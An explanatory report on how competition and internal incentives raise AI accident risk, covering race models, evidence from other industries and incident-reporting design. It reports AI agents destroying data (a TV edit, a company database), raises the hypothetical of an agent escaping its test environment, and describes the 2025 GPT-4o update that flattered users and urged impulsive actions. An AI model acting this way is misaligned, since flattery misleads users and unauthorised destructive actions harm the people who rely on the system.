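# Competitive pressure and organisational goals as causes of AI accidents, and the sharing of incident reports between organisations

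## What counts as an AI accident, and why organisations matter

An AI accident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or breaks a limit that people set for it, without anyone intending it. The study of these accidents is new and borrows heavily from older work on accidents in reactors, ferries, aircraft and hospitals. Investigators in those fields came to look beyond the broken part or the operator and examine the organisation's staffing, its schedule and which warnings reached its managers. Companies that build and use AI face the same kinds of choices, often under pressure from competitors.

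### Terms

An *incident* is any event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit set for it, whether or not anyone intended it. An *accident* is an incident that nobody intended. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did not, such as when an engineer notices that a program is about to erase the wrong files and stops it.

A *developer* is an organisation that trains an AI model. *Deployment* means putting an AI system to use, either for customers or inside the organisation that built it, and a *deployer* is an organisation that does this. One company can fill both roles. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI, which develops and deploys ChatGPT. If an insurance company offers its customers a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5, OpenAI is the developer and the insurer is the deployer.

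Other writers define these terms differently. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. They count near misses as incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from press reports, does too, according to the definition quoted in *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses "incident" only for actual harm and classes near misses as "hazards" (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). The European Union's AI Act defines only a "serious incident" (European Commission, *Article 3*).

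| Source | What counts as an incident | Near misses | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perset and Aranda (OECD) | Actual harm from an AI system's development, use or malfunction | Excluded | Included |
| European Commission (AI Act, "serious incident") | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law | Excluded | Not mentioned |
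| Richards and colleagues (AI Incident Database) | Alleged harm or near harm | Included | Included in practice |
| Wei and Heim | Events that did or could have caused harm | Included | Included |

These differences make counts from different sources hard to compare. Cases where an AI system breaks a limit without causing harm are especially hard to classify. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) might get out of its test environment and damage nothing. Under the OECD's wording, that is at most a hazard. But there is good reason to call it an incident, because a safeguard has failed and other organisations that rely on a similar one would want to know.

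### Accidents and misuse

Hoffmann sorted AI harm into six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional, and used them to classify a random sample of 200 entries from the AI Incident Database. The largest group, with 89 entries, was AI failures, meaning errors, malfunctions and biased output. Incidents enter the database through press coverage, so the sample cannot show how common each kind of harm is in the world. It does show that accidents make up a substantial share of recorded incidents, alongside fraud and deepfakes.

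The argument for separating accidents from misuse is that they call for different remedies. Misuse involves someone who wants the harm and who can be stopped, prosecuted or denied access. Accidents are unintended, and their causes lie in how the developer and deployer designed, tested and supervised the system. Competition and deadlines would harm this same work. The distinction is imperfect, because a company in a hurry may also release a system with weak safeguards against misuse.

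Intent comes in degrees. Hoffmann places negligence and "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm" between unforeseeable mishaps and deliberate attacks. Outsiders can rarely see enough of a company's decisions to tell these apart, so Hoffmann treats doubtful cases as unintentional. An organisation that cuts testing short to meet a launch date falls in this middle ground. It may be badly at fault, but any resulting harm is still an accident because the organisation did not want it.

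Cars with driver-assistance software are a consumer example. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, investigated crashes of these cars and found many in which the software passed control to the driver less than one second before impact. Drivers were supposed to be watching, but people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs their intervention. Hoffmann reports that the regulator traced part of this inattention to the manufacturers' design choices.

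In the second example, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an AI agent wiped the finished edit of a television season and with it months of work. The deletion was the technical fault, but somebody had given the agent access to the production server, and it was running without supervision.

### Behind the technical fault

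The British psychologist James Reason, in *Human error* (2000), describes two ways of explaining such events. In the "person approach", investigators look for whoever slipped and respond with discipline, retraining or another written procedure. In the "system approach", they assume that people err and examine why the defences around them did not hold. Reason observes that managers like the person approach because it separates the individual's act from the institution's responsibility. But it also leaves in place whatever provoked the error, so the next person can make the same mistake.

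The loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* shows what the system approach adds. This car ferry capsized in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Someone had failed to close them, but *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) traces the accident further back, to an overworked crew that was too small and to strong pressure from management to keep a tight docking schedule at Dover. The official inquiry concluded that the people on the spot had inherited the system's defects more than they had caused the disaster.

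Reason also used statistics from nuclear power, because a critic could say that hindsight finds a bad manager behind any single disaster. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which runs an event-reporting network for utilities, had analysed 180 reports from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52% of these causes and design deficiencies 33%. Reason estimated that operators initiated only about 8%.

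That last figure matches a single line of the breakdown, "failure to follow procedures", which is 16% of the 52%, so it holds only if poor training and miscommunication are counted against the organisation and never against the operator. The data also provide little evidence about deadlines. "Deficient planning or scheduling" accounts for about 5% of all root causes. Time pressure could be part of a larger item, such as deficient procedures or documentation, but the categories don't separate it out. The figures support the claim that most causes lie away from the control room, but they do not establish that commercial or schedule pressure produced those causes.

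There is little comparable evidence for AI. Richards and colleagues point to one exception, Carl Macrae's 2022 study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including structural, organisational, cultural and technological ones. The study was possible because public bodies had investigated the crash and published their findings. For most AI incidents, the only record is news coverage, which tends to describe the immediate cause.

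Reason is best known for his model of how causes combine to produce an accident. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces the model's development over some ten years, under the direct influence of John Wreathall. In the model, a hazardous system has several layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained staff and procedures. Each layer has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, except that these holes keep opening, closing and moving. A single hole seldom causes harm, but an accident happens when holes in many layers line up for a moment and the hazard passes through all of them. Some holes come from "active failures", which are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from "latent conditions", such as understaffing, time pressure and unworkable procedures, which designers and senior managers create, sometimes years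 earlier.

Latent conditions matter so much because they can weaken several defences at once. Suppose three independent checks stand between a faulty AI system and its users, and each misses one fault in ten. Together they let through one fault in a thousand. If a rushed launch makes each check miss three in ten, they let through 27 in a thousand. One decision by senior managers has made each check three times worse and the whole defence 27 times worse. These numbers are invented, and Reason's model does not supply real ones. Reason admitted in 1990 that the underlying idea was "far from being a workable theory", and that it would fail if investigators could recognise latent failures only after the accident they led to.

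### Whether some accidents are inevitable

The American sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are inevitable in technologies with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that the parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one failure sets off the next, with no slack or delay in which to step in. His model case was the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. As he later described it in *Accidents, Normal*, four failures coincided. Three of them had happened before, and operators would have handled any one of the four easily. Together they produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Adding safety devices may not prevent such accidents, since each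 device adds parts that can interact.

Wei and Heim take the theory to imply that severe incidents with general-purpose AI are inevitable over time. Some AI agents do look tightly coupled. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, which leaves a human supervisor almost no time to react. But coupling is partly a choice. A deployer can require approval before any deletion, or keep copies out of the agent's reach, and accept that the work will be slower.

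Normal accident theory only partly supports the view that competition causes accidents. In Perrow's purest case, nobody does anything seriously wrong and production pressure plays no part. Perrow did not class Bhopal, Chernobyl or the *Challenger* shuttle disaster as normal accidents, because they came from large, avoidable mistakes. Perrow saw production pressure at work in accidents of this ordinary kind, which are far more common than normal accidents. Pressure also increases the number of small failures, and so the chance that some of them will combine into a normal accident. Economics can also affect safety earlier, when engineers choose a design. According to Perrow, American utilities scaled up a compact naval reactor to an unsafe size to make electricity more cheaply.

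A group of researchers around Todd La Porte at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Perrow by studying organisations that run hazardous systems with very few accidents: US air traffic control, Pacific Gas and Electric's power system, and two nuclear aircraft carriers. They found organisations that switched between central and local control. Perrow had argued that complex, tightly coupled systems need the first for speed and the second for understanding, but can hardly have both. In routine work, the senior person decides. When the load rises, authority passes to whoever has the relevant skill, and colleagues gather unasked around an overloaded controller to watch for danger. In an emergency, everyone moves to a rehearsed role. James Reason adds that these organisations are constantly preoccupied with the possibility of failure.

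These "high-reliability organisations" worked under considerable time pressure, so pressure alone does not make accidents inevitable. How far this finding applies to other organisations is disputed. The researchers chose organisations with good records, and a good record over some years can be partly luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found the high-reliability account inadequate, according to Perrow, who was himself a party to the dispute. A more important limitation for AI is that air traffic control, a navy and a regulated utility do not face commercial competitors who might launch first. These cases show that people can run dangerous technology well, but not whether they can do so while racing competitors.

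### Two questions and two decisions

The first question for this report is whether competition between organisations, and the goals they set themselves, raise the risk of accidents. This involves *competitive pressure*, meaning what an organisation expects to gain by moving before its rivals or lose by moving after them, and *production pressure*, the push inside an organisation to meet schedules, output targets or budgets. The second question is whether organisations can lower that risk by sharing reports of what went wrong, in the hope that one can learn from another's near miss. The nuclear figures above exist only because utilities reported their events to a common body.

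Each question involves a different choice. The *safety decision* is how much *safety effort* to make, meaning the money, staff time and delay an organisation accepts to lower the chance of an accident. The *reporting decision* is whether to tell others about an incident or near miss. An organisation can do well on one and badly on the other. A developer that tests thoroughly and publishes every near miss will look worse in a public count than a careless competitor that publishes nothing, so the number of reports is a poor measure of an organisation's safety.

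A fine for causing harm gives a company a reason to take more care, but also a reason to keep quiet if an accident happens anyway. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries serve both learning and accountability, in part because the prospect of fines can deter the people whose reports a voluntary system needs. A *safe harbour*, a legal promise that a report made in good faith will not be used, or not fully used, against the reporter, makes people less afraid to report but may also give them less reason to be careful.

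## How competition between organisations lowers safety effort

A developer that tests its model for three more months lowers the chance of an accident, but a less careful competitor may launch in the meantime and win the customers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first. Direct data on how AI developers handle this trade-off are scarce. Researchers have mostly used game theory to work out what self-interested players would do under stated rules. Economists have also measured how competition affects care and quality in other industries.

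### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score finishes first and wins.

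The safety level the winner chose is the probability that its AI works. A level of 0.6 means a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect the outcome, because only the winner builds an AI.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and succeeds, the team gets 1 minus a number that Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". A team with zero enmity therefore does not care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

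The simplest case to work through has full enmity, capabilities between 0 and 1, and teams that all know one another's capabilities. Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.5. The leader would like to take every precaution, but that would lower its score to −0.2, and the runner-up could then win with any safety level below 0.7. The runner-up has reason to try, since at full enmity it gets nothing if the leader wins. To be sure of winning, the leader must score at least 0.5, which is what the runner-up would score with no precautions. The leader's safety level can therefore be at most 0.3, the size of its lead, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the runner-up's capability were 0.75, the lead would shrink to 0.05 and the risk would rise to 95%.

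If *n* points fall at random on a line from 0 to 1, they cut it into *n* + 1 pieces, each with an average length of 1/(*n* + 1). The leader's lead is one of these pieces, so the average risk of disaster, which is 1 minus the average lead, is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1). This is 2/3 with two teams and 3/4 with three. The general formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives the same values.

The runner-up never wins in this equilibrium. The leader has the better team and would prefer to be careful, but it cuts precautions because the runner-up could otherwise win by building a more dangerous AI. Lower enmity weakens this threat, because a runner-up that gains something from the leader's success is less willing to take that risk. For a given lead, halving enmity doubles the leader's safety level, up to the maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams, joint projects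 and mergers.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not know even that. To their surprise, they concluded that the danger increases as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
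|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity, capability 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, full enmity, capability 0 to 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, full enmity, capability 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity, capability 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

*Average risk of disaster in the race model.*

In every row, the safest case is the one in which teams don't know their position in the race. Such a team cannot tell whether cutting a corner would make it win, but it knows that doing so would make any victory more dangerous. This finding has limited practical use, because a company that tests its own models will inevitably learn roughly how good they are.

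The comparison between the last two columns matters more for policy, because making capabilities public can either raise or lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks and strong teams, which expect to win, are careful, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, any close race is dangerous, even one between two strong teams. In the case worked above, the two effects happen to balance, and the risk is 2/3 either way. Public knowledge raises the risk if capability counts for more (third row) and lowers it if the teams are less hostile (fourth row).

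The result also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled two states racing for a military technology and replaced this rule with a probability of winning that grows with the size of the lead. They called the strength of this link "decisiveness". At a decisiveness of 1, a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time, and at 50 it wins more than 99% of the time. More decisive races were usually more dangerous. Public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness was high. In the case they plotted, the threshold was about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below that, public knowledge made the race safer, because states that discovered a wide gap between them had less reason to compete.

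Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, including the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried its own programme. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40. Better information might have slowed the race. But because the cases were chosen to illustrate the model, they cannot count as a test of it.

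A race can become more dangerous as the gap between rivals widens. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to control its risks. If the rivals are moderately hostile, the one behind holds back from the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile, a wider gap increases the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the paper.

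### When careless behaviour spreads

The teams in these models calculate their best move. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead assumed that teams copy whoever is doing well, and studied which behaviour would spread through a population. In each round of development, a team either follows safety precautions or skips them. Skipping them saves money and makes the team faster, but it may cause a setback that wipes out everything the team has earned.

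In their example, careless teams move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. In a short race, where the final prize matters far more than any earnings along the way, this gives two thresholds. The first is a 1/3 probability of a setback, above which the teams would all do better if they were all careful. If they all skip precautions, they collect the prize 1.5 times as fast, but each keeps it only if it avoids a setback.

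The second threshold is the probability of a setback at which carelessness stops spreading. A careless team takes the whole prize from a careful one, while two teams of the same kind split it. For a team equally likely to meet either kind, carelessness is the better strategy until that probability reaches about 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, carelessness spreads even though every team would be better off if all were careful. Adding teams widens this range, because a single careless team is enough to beat all the careful ones.

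When the probability of a setback is below 0.33, Han and colleagues find that skipping precautions serves the teams best, and they warn that regulation in that range could do harm. This conclusion depends on their measure of welfare, which is the average payoff of the racing teams. A setback probability of 0.3 might be acceptable to developers but much too high for the people affected by the product.

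### Models from 2026

In the early models, rivals have little opportunity to watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily in the background, more slowly than the firms' top speed. Only while the leading firm's capability exceeds the level that safety research has reached can a disaster strike, at any time, and permanently end both firms' profits.

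The firms race if the hazard is low, but keep to the pace of safety research if it is high, even without a regulator. At intermediate levels of hazard, either outcome can sustain itself, so firms in two industries with identical technology could behave differently depending on what they expect each other to do.

As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose that developing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and that safety research moves at half that speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research would then reduce profit growth by 5 percentage points a year. By the formulas of Fudenberg and Koh, the two firms together do better by holding back only if racing carries a hazard equivalent to more than 5% a year. At 3% a year they would earn more by racing, although most people outside the firms would find such a risk appalling. The calculation includes only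 the firms' own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of losses to society.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build up a lead before its rival responds. This is compatible with the finding that information is dangerous, because the two results concern different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn how far ahead or behind each team is and then make one choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can speed up in response when a rival does. Developers release models every few months and respond to one another's releases, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

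Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the reasons AI companies race. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, while its spending on safety research stays fixed. The companies are therefore choosing how much to delay, which is one form of safety effort.

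In this model, a company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger enough. If a common rule bound all three companies, they would accept a month's delay that lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which would make up for receiving their profits later. A company that is racing the others requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each company bears only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 points because a month's delay lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize.

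With these values, three racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance would be 53% with two racing companies and 81% with four or five. Under a common rule, three companies would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. If speed had no effect on who won the prize, their chance would be 12%.

Gan makes clear that these are scenarios, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that three companies would race at the assumed speed, which partly guarantees that the contest will look important. The share of the extra risk from racing that is attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. It is about 91% if Gan removes the contest first, but only about 39% if Gan first makes each company bear all the danger that its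 own research adds. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, so neither percentage means much alone.

The number of competitors also matters in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). As more firms enter the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect the race to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

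The models differ on what a single company can achieve by slowing down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving company keeps. At the values Gan chose, rivals don't respond to a small slowdown, and even a large one achieves much less than a rule that binds every company.

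### The assumptions behind the result

All of these models give a large reward for being ahead, and most of the danger disappears without that reward. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states choose full safety when a lead hardly affects who wins. In Gan's model, halving the strength of the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

It is unclear how large this reward is in the actual AI market. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons to expect an advantage for early movers. Users supply data that improve the product, a good model helps its developer build the next one, and switching is costly for customers once an AI system is part of their work. But several developers sell models that do similar jobs, and many customers can change supplier. A company that wrongly believes the winner will take everything may still base its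 safety decisions on that belief.

The models also assume that safety work slows firms down. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) makes this explicit by having firms divide their spending between safety and performance. Some safety work, such as longer testing, does delay a launch. Other safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, so competition should encourage it.

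Cheaper safety may help less than expected, however. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of a model by Trager and co-authors, describes a breakthrough that lets every company make its systems safer at little cost. The companies can keep the extra safety or use it to push performance further at the old level of risk. Competition favours the second choice and can cancel the safety benefit completely. The exception is a company already near the limit of achievable performance, because it has little more performance to gain.

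Gan's figures show a partial version of this effect. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, up from 5%, the companies would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

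Competition can lead companies to cut precautions even when they can't push the damage onto outsiders. Armstrong's model has no outsiders, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) makes explicit that a disaster reduces every team's payoff to zero, including that of the team responsible. The teams still cut precautions. Real companies often can push the damage onto others, which makes the problem worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-made intimate images, where the victims are often neither the developer nor its customers. Most AI accidents are also small enough for the company to survive, unlike the disasters in the models.

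### When competition makes companies more careful

Buyers who can recognise a careless supplier may reverse the effect. In the model by Han and colleagues, a careless team risks being discovered by others and earning nothing in that round. A later variant, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), describes the penalty as customers refusing to adopt the product. In a long race, where steady income matters more than a distant prize, a high chance of exposure makes carelessness rare. In a short race, the same chance has little effect because the income a team might lose is trivial compared with the prize. A company that expects to dominate the market within two years therefore has less to fear from a bad reputation than one that expects to sell software for decades.

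Reputation also deters only the harms that buyers notice and care about. A deployer will look for another supplier if its agent keeps deleting files, but it may not notice if the same agent leaks third parties' personal data.

Liability can make a company pay for harms that its customers would ignore. Choi and colleagues studied firms that must decide whether to deploy an AI system now or test it for longer. They began with a single firm and found that making it pay for all the harm can lead it to delay systems that are worth having, because it does not receive all the benefits. If users gain twice as much as the firm earns, the firm has the right incentive when it pays for a third of the harm.

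With two firms, correct liability is no longer enough. Each may still deploy too early in order to gain market share, even when both would earn more by waiting. This can happen merely because each expects the other to deploy, which Choi and colleagues describe as a race driven by fear of missing out.

Competition can also make firms more cautious. If the two firms' systems use similar technology, one firm's deployment shows the other whether its own system is safe. When testing in advance is unreliable, each firm prefers to let its rival take the risk of deploying first, so that it can learn from the result. Both may then wait longer to deploy than would maximise their joint profit. This depends on the waiting firm being able to see what went wrong at its rival, which often depends on whether the rival reports it.

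### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a version of the race in pairs. Players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

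The data did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate measure of players' attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

In a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players, the odds that a player chose the unsafe option were about 80 to 90% higher if the opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. The paper's title mentions this result, but the evidence for it is weaker. It was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113).

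The experiment is consistent with the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, an assumption behind the conditional strategies in Han's earlier model. It does not show that competition causes carelessness, because every pair competed under the same rules and no group played without a rival. The players also risked small personal payoffs, whereas company managers answer to investors, staff and regulators.

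### Measurements from other industries

Economists have looked for the same effect in real markets. One of the largest studies, *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues, 2013), analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Drivers choose the garage and want their cars to pass. If a garage wrongly passes a polluting car, the exhaust harms everyone who breathes it.

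Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing the car, which explains why their owners might be lenient. Rules limited competition on price, so leniency was one of the few ways a garage could attract customers. The comparison is observational, so cars in areas with many garages may differ from cars elsewhere in ways the data do not capture, but the pattern of lost customers makes such differences a less likely explanation.

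Structural biologists compete to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records objective measures of each structure's quality. They estimated how important each structure would have looked before anyone had solved it. The most promising structures attracted more competing teams, and those teams finished faster and produced work of lower quality.

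Important proteins might be harder to work on, which would also lower the quality of their structures. Hill and Stein therefore looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. The link between a structure's promise and poor quality was weaker in this group. Difficulty alone would have affected both groups, so the comparison suggests that the race caused some of the drop in quality. This made the scientific record less accurate, but nobody was hurt.

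In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with higher accident rates, particularly among smaller carriers. This is evidence about the effect of profits more than the effect of competition. Competition could reduce safety by lowering profits, but recessions and bad management also lower profits. American airline accident rates continued to fall after Congress opened the industry to competition in 1978, so any harm from competition was smaller than the gains from better aircraft, training and air traffic control.

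The clearest evidence against this effect comes from nuclear power. When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes over the same period at reactors that utilities had kept. This comparison controls for fixed differences between plants and for industry-wide trends. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

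Hausman measured safety using events such as fires, unplanned shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for this kind of study to detect a change in their frequency. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a general decline in day-to-day care than against a small rise in the chance of a meltdown.

### Why the findings differ

Competition rewards different things in the four industries. A garage can gain customers by being lenient, and a laboratory gains credit by being first. A reactor's owner gains little from beating other plants, because each plant can sell all the power it produces at the market price. The owner earns money by keeping the reactor running, so an unplanned shutdown reduces income as well as being a safety problem. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and consolidation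 raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%, mainly through fewer and shorter outages. Better maintenance and management could have improved both profit and safety.

The cases also differ in oversight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down. Emissions inspectors also had a regulator, but the state could not easily tell whether a car had passed because it was clean or because the test was lenient. Structural biologists had an archive that recorded the quality of their work, but credit still went mostly to whoever published first, because the people giving it cared more about priority than quality.

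Developers of the most advanced AI models resemble the laboratories in expecting large gains from being first. They also resemble the garages when the people harmed are not the ones paying. But businesses that buy AI systems want them to work, and a developer whose product often fails will lose sales, much as a reactor owner loses income during a shutdown. Competition could therefore improve AI systems in ways that customers notice every day while weakening precautions against rare accidents or harm to other people. A study that counted only everyday faults would then find that competition had made AI safer.

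## How an organisation's own goals work against safety

Managers can count releases, new users and days behind schedule, but they can rarely tell how many accidents an extra month of testing prevented. An organisation that rewards what it can count may therefore get less safety effort than it wants, even if it has no competitors.

### Rewarding the work that managers can measure

A standard economic model of this problem comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which examines what happens when an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks. The paper begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity and writing to drill whatever the tests covered. In 1989, one teacher in South Carolina gave her classes the answers to improve her own rating.

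In the simplest version, an employee divides effort between two tasks. The employer benefits from both but can measure only one, and pays a fixed salary plus a bonus proportional to that measure. The strain of working depends only on the employee's total effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so on a fixed salary alone they will work that much and divide their time as the employer asks.

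Suppose an engineer on a fixed salary willingly works 40 hours a week, and the value of the product is the hours spent on testing multiplied by the hours spent on new features, so an untested product is worth nothing. The company asks for 20 hours of each, which gives a value of 400. It then introduces a bonus for features. Every hour moved from testing to features raises the engineer's pay at no extra effort, so the engineer stops testing. Even if the bonus persuades the engineer to work 50 hours, the product's value is 0 × 50 = 0. The company would do better with no bonus, even if it counts features accurately.

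Real engineers often care about testing for its own sake, so a bonus for feature work would draw only part of their effort away from testing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations also cover this case. Let *F* be the value to the company of one more hour on features, *T* the value of one more hour of testing, and *d* the hours of testing lost for each hour added to features. If the company can measure feature work accurately, the best bonus per hour of feature work is *F* − *dT*. With *F* at $100, *T* at $150 and *d* at one half, the best bonus is $25, compared with $100 if no testing were lost. If *T* rises to $200, the best bonus is zero.

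An employer who knew these values would keep the bonus small. But the value of testing is the hardest to know, because much of it lies in accidents that never happen. A company that underestimates it will set the bonus too high. Releases will then speed up, but the company's figures won't show what it has lost. Promoting the people who ship the most can have the same effect.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as evidence that firms understand the problem. Franchise owners keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit reward for sales or profit. Managers rewarded this way might neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they don't own. The example fits the model, but it concerns the upkeep of property rather than accidents.

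### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI developers face a version of this problem when they train a model. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's answers using several reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The post-mortem describes no specific person who was harmed. But OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so the model broke a limit OpenAI had set, which nobody had intended.

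The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which show whether users liked an answer but not whether it was good for them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

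OpenAI then relied on similar measurements to decide whether to launch. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems, but none of the checks before launch measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive figures and chose to launch, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

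The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good.

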